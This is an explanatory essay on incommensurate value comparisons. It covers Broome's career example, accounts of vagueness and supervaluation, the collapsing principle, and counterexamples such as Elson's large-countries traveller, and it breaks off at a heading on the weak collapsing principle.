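# Vague betterness comparisons, the collapsing principle and parity

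## Comparisons in which neither option is clearly better

In the philosophy of value, two options are *incommensurate* when neither is definitely better than the other and they are not definitely equally good. The usual examples are choices between careers, holidays, works of art and public policies. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how to explain such cases. People may not know which option is better, or there may be nothing definite to know. The question matters for rational choice because, on a standard theory, a choice is rational only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. As Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), incommensurate options can leave a person with no option that meets this test.

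Every comparison is in some respect, even if nobody states it. One career may be better than another for income and worse for adventure, and the hard question is which is better overall for the person choosing. The respect must also apply to the things compared. It makes no sense to ask whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, and philosophers set such cases aside. They are interested in cases where the question makes sense but still seems to have no definite answer.

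### A career with a variable salary

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome describes a person choosing between two careers. Career A offers travel and adventure. The other offers security and a regular income, and its salary can vary while everything else about it stays the same. Broome gives no figures, but suppose the secure career is definitely better for this person if it pays more than 80,000 a year, and A is definitely better if the secure career pays less than 60,000. From 60,000 to 80,000, neither is definitely better.

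The secure career at 70,000 and A are not definitely equally good, as a small pay rise shows. The secure career is definitely better at 72,000 than at 70,000. If the career at 70,000 were exactly as good as A, the extra 2,000 would make it better than A. But 72,000 is still between 60,000 and 80,000, the range in which the secure career is not definitely better than A. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument, and it is also the usual starting point for her view that there is a further relation, parity.

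The pay rise shows that equality is not definitely true at 70,000. This does not by itself show that equality is definitely false, and the rival explanations differ on whether it is definitely false.

### Comparatives and the standard configuration

A *comparative* is a relation of the form "more F than", such as "redder than" or "better than". Broome treats the asymmetry and transitivity of comparatives as principles of logic. *Asymmetry* means that if X is better than Y, then Y is not better than X. *Transitivity* means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Both principles are conditional, so neither requires that one of any two options be better.

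Both ordinary speech and reflection on value support the transitivity of "better than". In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) repeat an example that uses an invented word. Anyone who learns that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred can conclude that John is glofer than Fred, without knowing what "glof" means. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive, but most writers on incommensurate options assume that it is.

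The pay-rise test used a slight extension of transitivity, which Broome calls extended transitivity. X is better than Z if X is better than Y and Y is equally as good as Z, or if X is equally as good as Y and Y is better than Z.

To study these cases, Broome uses a *standard configuration*, which consists of a continuous chain of items, each more F than the next, and one fixed item outside the chain, the *standard*. Items at the top of the chain are more F than the standard, and the standard is more F than items at the bottom. The question is how the standard compares with the items in the middle. In the career example, the chain consists of the secure career at every possible salary, and A is the standard. Broome's other examples compare a reddish-purple patch with a band of colour running from red to yellow, and Stonehenge with a chain of churches running from St Peter's down to a village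 chapel.

The salaries in that middle zone cannot all make the secure career exactly as good as A. If it is exactly as good as A at 70,000, then by extended transitivity it is better than A at 70,001 and worse at 69,999. At most one salary can therefore make it equal to A, but the zone here is 20,000 wide. "Heavier than" has one point of equality and a definite answer everywhere else, but "better than" seems to need something more.

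### Borderline cases and three accounts of vagueness

One possible explanation is vagueness. A *borderline case* of a vague word is one where the word neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres tall may be a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again won't settle whether he is tall, because we already know his height.

Comparatives can have borderline cases too, though not all of them do. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, contrasts "taller than" with "balder than". "Tall" is vague, yet once two people's heights are settled there is a sharp answer to which is taller. In the late 1920s Gandhi had short, thin hair spread fairly evenly over his head, while Churchill had longer and thicker hair with empty patches. There may be no definite answer to which of them was balder, because "balder than" depends on several things and nothing fixes precisely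 how much thickness makes up for how much coverage. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, calls this a vague "exchange rate" between dimensions. The exchange rate between salary and adventure may well be vague in the same way.

The career example produces a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about vague words. The secure career at 90,000 is better than A. If a secure career is better than A, cutting its pay by a single unit surely cannot change that. Repeating this step 40,000 times leads to the false conclusion that the secure career at 50,000 is also better than A. The three main accounts of vagueness differ over where this reasoning fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry surveys these accounts and their difficulties.

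*Epistemicism* holds that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location nobody can know. On this view, one of the 40,000 pay cuts makes the difference. The secure career might overtake A at 71,300, for example, but no amount of thought would reveal it. This lets epistemicists keep ordinary logic. Critics find it close to miraculous that words people use so roughly could have such precise boundaries. Epistemicists reply that speakers never had to set the boundaries, because much of a word's meaning is settled by default.

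A theory of *degrees of truth* replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual change. Statements take values from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true), and each pay cut makes "the secure career is better than A" very slightly less true. The usual rules for compound statements cause a problem. They give an "and" statement the value of its lowest part and an "or" statement the value of its highest. Suppose that at a salary of 70,000 "the secure career is better" and "A is better" both have the value 0.5. Then "the secure career is better and A is better" also has the value 0.5, although asymmetry rules it out completely. Broome accepts degrees of truth but holds that some cannot be ranked against each other, so they do not form a single line from 0 to 1.

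### Supervaluation, worked through

The third account is *supervaluation*, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975 and Broome uses in his later work. A *sharpening* is an acceptable way of making a vague word fully precise. According to supervaluation, a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and borderline if the sharpenings disagree.

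For the two careers, a sharpening of "better than" can take the form of a salary threshold. Above the threshold the secure career is better than A, below it A is better, and at the threshold the two are equal. Let every figure strictly between 60,000 and 80,000 be an acceptable threshold. Three of them give these verdicts on the secure career:

| Threshold | Secure career at 70,000 | Secure career at 72,000 | Secure career at 85,000 |
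|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | better than A | better than A | better than A |
| 70,000 | equal to A | better than A | better than A |
| 75,000 | worse than A | worse than A | better than A |

At 85,000 the secure career is better on every acceptable threshold, so it is definitely better. At 70,000 it is better on some acceptable thresholds, while A is better on others. The rise to 72,000 makes the secure career better on a few more, such as 71,000, but A remains better on thresholds above 72,000. The secure career is still definitely better at 72,000 than at 70,000, because this is true on every sharpening. A rise can therefore be a real improvement without settling the comparison with A.

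No part of the statement "the secure career at 70,000 is better than A, or worse than A, or equal to A" is definitely true, because each part is false on some threshold. But every threshold makes one part true, so the whole statement is definitely true. Likewise, a borderline tall man is, on this account, definitely either tall or not tall, although neither description is definitely true of him. Someone who accepts supervaluation can therefore keep the *trichotomy*, the thesis that comparable options must be related as better, worse or equally good, while admitting that none of the three relations definitely holds here.

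This result assumes that no sharpening of "better than" has a gap, meaning a range in which neither option is better and they are not equal. Suppose that on one sharpening the secure career is better above 74,000, A is better below 66,000, and there is a gap between those figures. The three-way statement is false at 70,000 on that sharpening, so it would not be definitely true. Broome argues that at least some sharpenings must be free of gaps. He cannot rule out gaps in the rest on logical grounds, and relies instead on having found no clear example of a gappy comparative in ordinary language. The three-way statement is therefore a plausible addition to the vagueness view, but does not follow from it.

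Supervaluation also has a drawback. Each sharpening has exactly one threshold, so it is definitely true that some exact salary is the tipping point, although no particular salary is definitely the tipping point. Critics complain that supervaluationists say a sharp boundary exists and then take the claim back. The complaint is reasonable, but epistemicists are badly placed to make it, since they accept a real tipping point that nobody can find.

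### Hard and soft incommensurateness

Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* separates two ways in which options can be incommensurate. *Soft incommensurateness* consists wholly of vagueness about which option is better. In *hard incommensurateness*, it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

The difference shows up when one asks, for each salary, whether the secure career is better than A and whether A is better than the secure career. Each question has its own range of borderline salaries. If both ranges run from 60,000 to 80,000, as they do with the thresholds above, the vagueness is what Broome calls matching. The ranges might instead overlap only in part. In either case, all the incommensurateness is soft.

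But the ranges might not meet. If it is borderline whether the secure career is better only from 75,000 to 80,000, and borderline whether A is better only from 60,000 to 65,000, then at 70,000 the secure career is definitely not better than A, and A is definitely not better than the secure career. They are not equal either, because if they were, the secure career at 72,000 would be better than A, and it definitely is not. This case combines hard incommensurateness with vagueness at its edges. Broome first argued in 1997 that this combination is impossible, using a principle about lopsided comparisons that he named the collapsing principle.

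### Four explanations and their vocabulary

Four explanations compete for cases like the secure career at 70,000.

On the ignorance view, one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds, but the person cannot tell which. Donald Regan defends a view of this kind for goodness in general. This view requires no change to the logic of "better than", but its defenders have to explain why learning more about the two careers, or getting advice from people who have tried both, so often doesn't help the person tell which relation holds.

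On the incomparability view, no relation of relative value holds between the options. Joseph Raz takes this view of his own example, a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Constantinescu objects that the view exaggerates the distance between such options and makes arguing over Pushkin and Tolstoy as absurd as comparing a sound with a colour. A defender of Raz can answer that literary greatness at least applies to both writers, whereas a sound and a colour share no such standard. It is harder to explain how A could be incomparable with the secure career at 70,000, since A can readily be compared with a career that differs from that one only in pay.

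*Vagueness.* It is indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations holds. This is Broome's view, and Elson and Constantinescu share it.

Ruth Chang holds that the options are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, which is distinct from better, worse and equally good.

If the explanation is vagueness, the case is soft. If it is incomparability or parity, the case is hard, and these two explanations differ on whether anything positive can be said about how the options compare. Dorr and colleagues reject both because they hold that the trichotomy is part of the logic of every comparative. Ignorance fits the scheme less neatly. If one relation definitely holds and people merely cannot discover it, the options only appear to be incommensurate. But Elson notes that if epistemicism is right and vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, the boundary between the vagueness and ignorance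 explanations becomes unclear.

Writers on this subject use its terms differently, which can mislead readers. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". She reserves the word for things that share no scale of units, though one may still be better than the other. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry uses "incomparable" only for options that stand in no positive relation of value. Constantinescu applies "incomparable" even to vague cases. Broome wrote of hard and soft "indeterminacy" in 1997 and later changed to "incommensurateness".

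Below, "incommensurate" has Broome's later, broader sense, which leaves open whether a case is hard or soft, and "incomparable" has the encyclopedia's sense. The choice of definition affects whether incommensurateness could be a matter of vagueness. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, calls two items incommensurable only if neither is better and they are not equally good, which is close to what Broome calls hard. A merely vague comparison is not a case of incommensurability in that sense, whereas Broome's sense leaves open whether every case is one of vagueness.

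## The collapsing principle and the argument from it

Most people who believe in hard incommensurateness will want the hard zone to have vague edges, since it is difficult to accept that one extra unit of pay could take the secure career from definitely not better than A to definitely better. If Broome is right that a hard zone cannot have vague edges, they must either accept perfectly sharp edges or conclude that the incommensurateness is soft. Apart from the ordinary logic of comparatives, his argument needs one premise, the collapsing principle.

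### Three wordings of the principle

The 1997 paper sorts statements into true, false and neither, which correspond to definitely true, definitely false and borderline. The *special version* of the principle is that if it is false that Y is more F than X, but not false that X is more F than Y, then it is true that X is more F than Y.

The *general version* is that if "X is more F than Y" is more true than "Y is more F than X", then X is more F than Y. Broome uses "more true" loosely, to cover any way in which one statement rates higher than another for truth. For example, a statement that is neither true nor false is more true than a false one, so the special version is a case of the general version. The general version matters for theories with degrees of truth, where two borderline statements can differ in how true they are.

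In 2022 Broome restated the special version using the word "definitely": if Y is definitely not more F than X, and X is not definitely not more F than Y, then X is definitely more F than Y. The second condition holds if X is definitely more F than Y, or if it is borderline whether X is more F than Y. In the first case, the conclusion adds nothing. The principle therefore matters only in the borderline case, where it implies that a comparison that seemed to have no definite answer has one.

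The principle applies to a comparison and its reverse, such as "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than X", but not to a statement and its negation. As Broome remarks, someone who is more dead than alive is not necessarily dead. If the principle also applied to a statement and its negation, it would eliminate many borderline cases, since a man who is slightly more tall than not tall would count as definitely tall.

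The principle also applies only to comparatives in a strict sense. Gustafsson (2018) explains in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* that a strict comparative comes from a one-place predicate, as "heavier than" comes from "heavy". Chang had offered "much heavier than" as a counterexample to the principle. If one crate is nine kilograms heavier than another, it may be borderline whether it is much heavier, but the lighter crate is definitely not much heavier than the other. Gustafsson replies that "much heavier than" is not itself a comparative, because "much" modifies a comparative that is already complete. English allows "somewhat heavier than" but not "somewhat much heavier than".

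### The scales and the suburb

Broome gives one direct argument for the principle. If it is false that Y is more F than X, and not false that X is more F than Y, then X has a clear advantage in respect of F. The slightest asymmetry in X's favour is enough to make X more F than Y, just as one object is heavier than another if the scales tip towards it at all.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Scales tip because one side is heavier, whereas the asymmetry between X and Y is that one statement about them is false and the other is borderline. An opponent will question whether that amounts to a difference in how F the two things are.

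Broome supports the principle with a thought experiment in which Canberra names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Two candidates remain, Exe and Wye. An investigation finds it false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is. If the two were equally great, or squarely in a hard zone, the officials might toss a coin. Here, Broome thinks, they need not hesitate, and it would be quite wrong to choose Wye. Since the suburb is meant to go to the greater Australian, the choice could not be this obvious unless Exe were the greater.

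There is another explanation of why Exe should win. On some sharpenings of "greater", Exe is greater, so choosing Wye would be a mistake. On the others neither is greater, so choosing Exe is not a mistake on any sharpening. That is reason enough to choose Exe, even if it remains borderline whether Exe is greater.

Chang objects instead that if the principle is true, the two findings that set up the example cannot both be correct, so they cannot be what makes Exe the right choice. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) connects this objection with Erik Carlson's point that the principle also works in reverse. If we find that Wye is definitely not greater and that Exe is not definitely greater, the principle implies that Exe is definitely *not* greater, which is no reason to name a suburb after Exe.

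Constantinescu answers that the general version settles the direction. Exe is in the band next to "definitely greater", so "Exe is greater" is more true than "Wye is greater". This captures why the example is persuasive, but the general version also works backwards. If Exe is not greater, then "Exe is greater" cannot be more true than "Wye is greater". Either way, the principle excludes the lopsided pair of findings, which is all the argument against vague edges needs. The positive case for the principle is still thin. Andersson (2015), in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, defends it against most objections but concludes that the debate seems to have reached a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for it.

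### The proof against vague edges

Suppose the hard zone for comparing the secure career with A runs from 66,000 to 74,000. In a band above it, up to 80,000, it is borderline whether the secure career is better, and in a band below it, down to 60,000, it is borderline whether A is better. Now suppose the secure career is at 75,000, just inside the upper band.

1. A is definitely not better than the secure career at 70,000, because 70,000 is in the hard zone.
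2. The secure career is definitely better at 75,000 than at 70,000.
3. A is therefore definitely not better than the secure career at 75,000. If A were better on some sharpening, transitivity would make A better than the secure career at 70,000 on that sharpening too, contrary to step 1.
4. It is borderline whether the secure career at 75,000 is better than A, because 75,000 is in the upper band. So it is not definitely not better.
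5. By the collapsing principle, from steps 3 and 4, the secure career at 75,000 is definitely better than A.

Step 5 contradicts step 4. Broome treats step 3 as obvious, and the derivation from transitivity follows Rabinowicz. The same reasoning applies to every salary in the upper band and, in reverse, to the lower band. At 62,000, for example, the secure career is definitely not better than A, and A is borderline better, so the principle implies that A is definitely better.

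The proof does not establish where the edge of the hard zone lies, and it could be anywhere from 74,000 to 80,000. But if the edge is at 77,400, the secure career is definitely not better than A at that salary and definitely better at 77,401.

Broome used the same argument in his book *Weighing Lives*, on a question about population. Many people think that adding a person whose wellbeing falls anywhere within a certain range makes the world neither better nor worse. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out the case with three people. Adam and Eve exist whatever happens, and Cain may be added. If Adam and Eve are equally well off in two worlds that include Cain, the world in which Cain is better off is the better one. The two worlds therefore cannot both be exactly as good as the world without Cain, and a believer in neutrality has to say that each is incommensurate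 with it.

The top of the neutral range is presumably vague. If Cain's level is in that vague region, it is borderline whether adding him makes the world better, but adding him definitely does not make it worse. The collapsing principle rules out this combination. Broome concludes that no level of wellbeing is definitely neutral. Rabinowicz instead gives up the principle to save the neutral range.

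### Matching, overlapping and non-overlapping vagueness

The principle excludes more than the proof suggests, including some arrangements with no hard zone. Besides matching vagueness, where the borderline ranges of "better than A" and "worse than A" coincide, Broome names *overlapping vagueness*, where they only partly coincide, and *non-overlapping vagueness*, where they do not meet.

Gaps in the sharpenings can produce all three. Suppose that each sharpening has a lower threshold, below which A is better, and an upper threshold, above which the secure career is better. Suppose also that the gap between the thresholds has the same width on every sharpening, and that the thresholds can fall anywhere between 60,000 and 80,000.

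| Width of gap | Borderline whether the secure career is better | Borderline whether A is better | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60,000 to 80,000 | 60,000 to 80,000 | matching |
| 8,000 | 68,000 to 80,000 | 60,000 to 72,000 | overlapping |
| 14,000 | 74,000 to 80,000 | 60,000 to 66,000 | non-overlapping |

With a gap of 14,000 there is a hard zone from 66,000 to 74,000, as in the proof. With a gap of 8,000 there is no hard zone, since both comparisons are borderline at 70,000. But at 75,000 A is definitely not better, while it is borderline whether the secure career is better. The principle excludes this lopsided pattern whether or not there is a hard zone at lower figures, which leaves only matching vagueness.

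Rabinowicz shows that the principle is equivalent to a symmetry claim, namely that if it is borderline whether X is better than Y, then it is borderline whether Y is better than X. Suppose first that the collapsing principle holds and that it is borderline whether X is better than Y. Y cannot be definitely better, because the asymmetry of betterness would then make X definitely not better. Nor can Y be definitely not better, because the principle would then make X definitely better. So it is borderline whether Y is better than X.

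Carlson proved the converse. Suppose that symmetry holds, that Y is definitely not better than X, and that X is not definitely not better than Y. If X were only borderline better than Y, then by symmetry Y would be borderline better than X, which contradicts the second assumption. So X is definitely better. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore accept that vagueness in a comparative is always symmetric, which is much less obvious than the remark about scales. By 2022 a counterexample from Elson had persuaded Broome that the principle is not true in every case, though he still thinks it may hold in common ones.

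Rabinowicz notices that the argument rules out only *definite* incommensurability. If some sharpenings have a gap at 70,000 and others do not, the two comparisons can still match. The principle does, however, rule out a gap of some minimum width on every sharpening. If every gap were at least 8,000 wide, no lower threshold could be above 72,000. A would then be definitely not better at 75,000, where the secure career may still be only borderline better, and the principle does not allow that combination. Broome gives this argument in general form, setting aside the possibility of gaps that shrink towards nothing from one sharpening to the next.

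### From vague betterness to soft incommensurateness

If a hard zone must have sharp edges, then "better than" cannot have one, because it is vague. Broome reasons that ordinary incommensurate comparatives are vague, that "better than" is one of them, and that its incommensurateness must therefore be soft.

He admits that the vagueness of "better than A" is less obvious than that of "red". "Redder than this patch" has a sharp boundary along a band of colours if the patch exactly matches a point on it. For a reddish-purple patch that matches no point, he argues that nobody can detect where such a boundary would be, and he does not believe that redness has undetectable boundaries. He says the same of value.

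Constantinescu supports the premise with another sorites series. It starts with a very bad novelist, and each novelist after that has slightly more insight, until the last is clearly better than David Lodge. Susceptibility to the sorites is a standard mark of vagueness.

None of this will persuade an epistemicist, who already accepts undetectable boundaries. Elson notes in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle is empty or trivial on this view. Every statement is then true or false, so "not false" already means "true". The argument is addressed to people who think vagueness leaves some statements without a definite truth value.

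Some defenders of hard incommensurateness might accept sharp edges. Broome imagines someone who thinks that one option is better than another only if it is better for some person and worse for nobody. On this view nobody can weigh one person's good against another's, and any two options that benefit different people are in a hard zone with a sharp edge. Broome replies with the example of a windfall that could go either to someone who already has everything or to someone in severe poverty. Anyone who believes in overall goodness will say it is better that the poor person gets it, which means weighing one person's good against another's.

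Once such weighing is possible, it is likely to be imprecise. Suppose one policy benefits Ann by 10 units and another benefits Bob by 6, and a unit for Bob may count for anything from one to two times as much as a unit for Ann. Bob's benefit is then worth between 6 and 12 of Ann's units, so which policy is better depends on which acceptable weight is used. Amartya Sen used ranges of weights like this to rank social arrangements, counting one as better than another if it is better on all the weights. His theory leaves some pairs unranked, which suggests hard incommensurateness, but it fits soft incommensurateness equally well if each set of weights is a sharpening. Broome points out that Sen never says that an option that fails the test is definitely *not* better.

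Many other writers say that in hard cases neither option is better and the two are not equally good. They may mean only that it is not true that either is better or that they are equally good, which is compatible with vagueness, although Raz explicitly rejects that reading. Broome expected little controversy once people saw that a hard zone could not have vague edges. Twelve years later Rabinowicz observed that the collapsing principle had not gained many followers.

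### Three types of soft indeterminacy

Soft incommensurateness has its own problems, which depend on what borderline statements are like. Broome describes three possibilities. In type (a), a borderline statement has no truth value, so "the secure career is better than A" and "A is better than the secure career" are neither true nor false throughout the zone. In type (b), the two statements share a value other than true or false, such as "indefinite" or a degree of 0.5, and keep it throughout the zone.

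Neither type allows for the idea that a higher salary makes it *more* true that the secure career is better. At first sight, the general version of the principle doesn't allow for it either. Suppose the degree of truth of "the secure career is better" rises evenly from 0 at 60,000 to 1 at 80,000, while that of "A is better" falls evenly from 1 to 0. At 71,000 the degrees are 0.55 and 0.45. The first statement is more true than its reverse, so by the general version the secure career is definitely better. The same holds at every salary above 70,000, and A is definitely better at every salary below it, so the zone shrinks to the single point 70,000.

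Type (c) avoids this by giving up the assumption that any two degrees of truth can be compared. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Adam Morton, Broome proposes that within the zone the two statements have *incomparable degrees of truth*. Each can become more or less true as the salary changes, but neither is ever truer than the other. His evidence comes from comparatives. If one patch is redder than another, "this patch is red" is truer of the redder patch. So where it is indeterminate which patch is redder, it must also be indeterminate which statement is truer.

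He fits this to supervaluation with a rule he calls *greatervaluation*. One statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on at least one more. In the career example without gaps, "the secure career at 72,000 is better than A" is true on every threshold below 72,000. It is therefore truer than the corresponding statement about 70,000, which is true only on thresholds below 70,000. "A is better than the secure career at 72,000" is true only on thresholds above 72,000. No threshold makes both this statement and its reverse true, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule gives only a sufficient condition for being truer, so it permits incomparable degrees without proving that there are any.

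The difficulty arises at the top of the zone. At 79,999, the secure career is better on every threshold except those in the last unit of pay, so it seems natural to say that "the secure career is better" is nearly true and "A is better" is nearly false. Since a nearly true statement is truer than a nearly false one, the general version of the principle would then make the secure career definitely better, which would put 79,999 outside the zone. Broome accepts that "the secure career is better than A" drops at once from true to not even nearly true when pay falls from above 80,000 to below it.

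He calls this paradoxical but recommends soft incommensurateness as the lesser of two evils, because at the edge of a hard zone the same statement would drop more abruptly, from true all the way to false. The comparison is fair for someone who already accepts the collapsing principle. But nobody can detect the drop at 80,000 either, and undetectable boundaries were his reason for thinking "better than" is vague. Both sharp edges follow from the principle, so someone who finds them equally hard to believe can give it up, and may then accept a hard zone with vague edges.

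Degrees of truth also give Broome a reason against hard zones that does not depend on the principle. If a hard zone runs from 66,000 to 74,000, a rise from 68,000 to 72,000 does not change how false it is that the secure career is better than A, or how false it is that A is better. The secure career gains on A up to 66,000, makes no gain over the next 8,000, and then starts gaining again. Broome finds this pause odd but calls the evidence inconclusive, since a defender of hard zones might explain the gradation differently. In 2022 he rests most of his case on choices made in sequence.

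## Counterexamples to the collapsing principle and what survives them

Broome proposed the collapsing principle as a principle of logic for all comparatives, so a single clear exception would refute it. The principle implies that if one option is definitely not better than another, it cannot be borderline whether the other is better. Critics therefore look for such pairs where it plainly is borderline. Garcia and Werkmäster (2024) observe that critics have often used cases where it is unclear whether some feature matters to the comparison, or whether the things compared have it.

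### Features that may not matter

Alf and Beth are philosophers who are equal in everything that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Rhetorical skill definitely does not make anyone a worse philosopher, and it is borderline whether it makes anyone a better one. So Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, and it is borderline whether Alf is. The collapsing principle implies that Alf is definitely better, which seems wrong. Carlson (2004) used examples like this in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* to argue that the principle is dubious. In another of his examples, two alarm clocks differ only in that one is waterproof, and it may be borderline whether waterproofing improves a clock that will probably never get wet.

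Broome replied in 2009 that he saw no reason to think there is indefinite relevance of this kind. The principle rules it out, and the example, he wrote in a passage that Elson quotes, "does not demonstrate there is; it assumes it". But the principle is itself in question, so Broome can't use it to dismiss the example either. Indefinite relevance also looks common. Constantinescu, who shares Broome's view of incommensurateness, points out that there may be no definite answer to whether attending mass is part of being religious.

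Constantinescu therefore accepts that Alf and Beth are a borderline case and narrows the principle. He separates genuinely comparative vagueness from vagueness that a comparative inherits from the word it comes from. The test is whether the comparison would still be borderline if that word were made completely precise.

Suppose Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal test, and Dee scores 75 on both. Stipulate that people are intelligent if and only if they score at least 51 on each test. Cee and Dee are then both definitely intelligent, but it is as unclear as before which of them is more intelligent, so the vagueness is in the comparison itself. Constantinescu argues that deciding whether rhetoric matters to being a good philosopher would also settle the comparison between Alf and Beth. Their case would then be outside the principle's scope. The two careers would still be within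 it, because a precise definition of "good career" need not fix how much adventure makes up for how much pay.

But the test does not clearly separate the cases. The stipulation about intelligence fixes who counts as intelligent, but not what makes one intelligent person more intelligent than another. A similar stipulation might count anyone who reaches a certain standard of rigour and originality as a good philosopher. Even if Alf and Beth were both well above that standard, it could still be borderline whether Alf's rhetoric makes him better. A ruling on what makes one philosopher *better* than another would settle that question, but a ruling of that kind would also settle the comparison between Cee and Dee.

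### Features that may not be present

Gustafsson published a counterexample in 2013 involving two prospective cavaliers, X and Y. They are alike in every relevant way except that X is definitely not bald and Y is borderline bald. Baldness definitely makes someone a worse cavalier, so Y is definitely not better than X. X is better if Y is bald, and otherwise the two are equally good, so it is borderline whether X is better. Broome's complaint about indefinite relevance does not apply, because baldness is definitely relevant here.

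A defender of the principle might answer that Y must at least be balder than X, since X is definitely not bald and this is not definite of Y. The two would then differ in something that matters. This answer relies on what Carlson in 2013 called the *monadic* collapsing principle, whose conditions each concern a single thing. According to this principle, if it is definite that one thing is not F, and not definite that a second thing is not F, then the second is definitely more F than the first.

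Carlson changed the example to show that the monadic principle has the same problem. Suppose Y is definitely bald, X is borderline bald, and, given their other qualities, each is a good cavalier if and only if he is not bald. Then Y is definitely not good and X is borderline good, so the principle implies that X is definitely better. But if X is bald too, there is no relevant difference between them.

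In *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, Andersson resists a parallel case about narrow-minded philosophers by applying the monadic principle again, to "not narrow-minded". Gustafsson replies that this defends the principle by assuming it. He adds that being "more not narrow-minded" than someone is not obviously the same as being less narrow-minded.

Gustafsson also rejected Broome's positive arguments for the principle. The cavalier example counts against the argument about naming a suburb, because a captain with one vacancy should plainly take X even though it is borderline whether X is better.

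### The traveller who prefers large countries

Elson went further in 2014 and derived a contradiction from the principle. He imagines being a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that is not large, but does not otherwise care about size. Russia's much greater size gives him no reason to prefer it to the United States, since both are large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The three are otherwise equally good holiday destinations for him.

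1. Ireland is definitely not better than France. It could be better only if Ireland were large and France were not.
2. It is borderline whether France is better than Ireland, since France is better if it is large and otherwise they are equally good.
3. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better than Ireland.
4. Only being large could make France better than Ireland, so France is definitely large.
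5. France is definitely not better than China. It is borderline whether China is better than France, since China is better if France is not large.
6. By the collapsing principle, China is definitely better than France.
7. China can be better only if France is not large, so France is definitely not large.

Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other, and step 4 already contradicts the assumption that France is borderline large. Supervaluation explains why steps 3 and 6 are mistaken. Every sharpening of "large" puts France either among the large countries or among the rest.

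| Comparison | If France is large | If France is not large |
|---|---|---|
| France and Ireland | France is better | equally good |
| China and France | equally good | China is better |
| China and Ireland | China is better | China is better |

Only the comparison between China and Ireland has the same answer in both columns, so it is the only one with a definite answer. The collapsing principle requires definite answers in the first two rows as well.

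Elson puts the result as a dilemma. If borderline cases are possible, the collapsing principle leads to contradictions and is false. If they are impossible, the principle has nothing to apply to, and vagueness cannot explain incommensurateness.

He can build similar cases from almost any vague word. Suppose one set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. If we compare a set of ten tall men with a set of ten tall men and one borderline tall man, the principle implies that the larger set is definitely settaller, so the borderline man must be definitely tall. But if we compare that larger set with a set of eleven tall men, the principle implies that the same man is definitely not tall.

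This treatment does not cover some comparisons. Suppose one navy has ten warships, and another has ten warships and three borderline warships. The principle implies that the second navy definitely has more warships. Elson, who takes the example from Broome, allows that this might be true even if none of the three is definitely a warship. But he doubts that anyone could restrict the principle to such cases without making it too narrow to support a general conclusion about value.

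### Gustafsson's reply and Broome's answer

Gustafsson agrees that cases like the cavaliers make the principle implausible, but in 2018 he denied that Elson had derived a contradiction. "Settaller than" is not a comparative in Broome's sense, since there is no word "settall" for it to come from. "More" means a greater number in "more tall men", but a higher degree in "more dangerous".

Carlson suggested a revised example that uses a real comparative, "more populous than". One country has ten million inhabitants, and another has ten million plus one borderline inhabitant, who lives on the border. The collapsing principle implies that the second country is definitely more populous. Gustafsson answers that populousness might come in finer degrees than whole inhabitants. A borderline inhabitant could then make a country slightly more populous without definitely giving it more inhabitants.

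Gustafsson responds similarly to the holiday example, where "better as a holiday destination" is clearly a comparative. Elson assumes that if two countries differ only in size, one can be better only if it is large and the other is not. Gustafsson suggests that one might also be better because it is large and the other is borderline large, or because it is borderline large and the other is not large. France could then be definitely better than Ireland even if it is only borderline large, and steps 4 and 7 would not follow.

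Broome answered on Elson's behalf in 2022. For this traveller, all large countries are equally good on every sharpening, and so are all countries that are not large. If France is only borderline large, then on some sharpening it is not large and is exactly as good as Ireland. France is therefore not definitely better than Ireland.

This answer depends on supervaluation, where every sharpening makes France either large or not large. Someone who treats "borderline large" as a status of its own could keep Gustafsson's alternative. But a traveller who ranked borderline large countries above countries that are not large would have different preferences from the ones Elson describes. Gustafsson says that if someone simply stipulated Elson's assumption, he would question whether the example was plausible. But it does not seem implausible that a person could care only whether a country is large.

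Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true. He calls Elson's case highly contrived, because on each sharpening no country that isn't large is better than any other that isn't. Most words lack this feature, since one light parcel can be heavier than another. He knows of no more natural property that has it, and he thinks the principle may well hold in common cases. But preferences with this feature are probably more common than he suggests. Someone who wants a room quiet enough to sleep in, and does not care about noise beyond that, has one. Broome also concedes that Carlson's and Gustafsson's counterexamples are effective, although less watertight than Elson's.

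He rightly adds that Elson's case contains no hard incommensurateness. If the traveller compares France with countries of every size, it is borderline whether the larger ones are better and whether the smaller ones are worse. Only countries of exactly France's size are in between, and they are definitely as good as France. In the cases of Alf and the cavaliers, the borderline question is also whether one option is better or the two are *equally good*. At the edge of a zone of hard incommensurateness, the question would be whether one option is better or *neither is better and they are not equally good*. A defender of Broome can therefore repair the principle by making an exception for equality.

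### The weak collapsing principle

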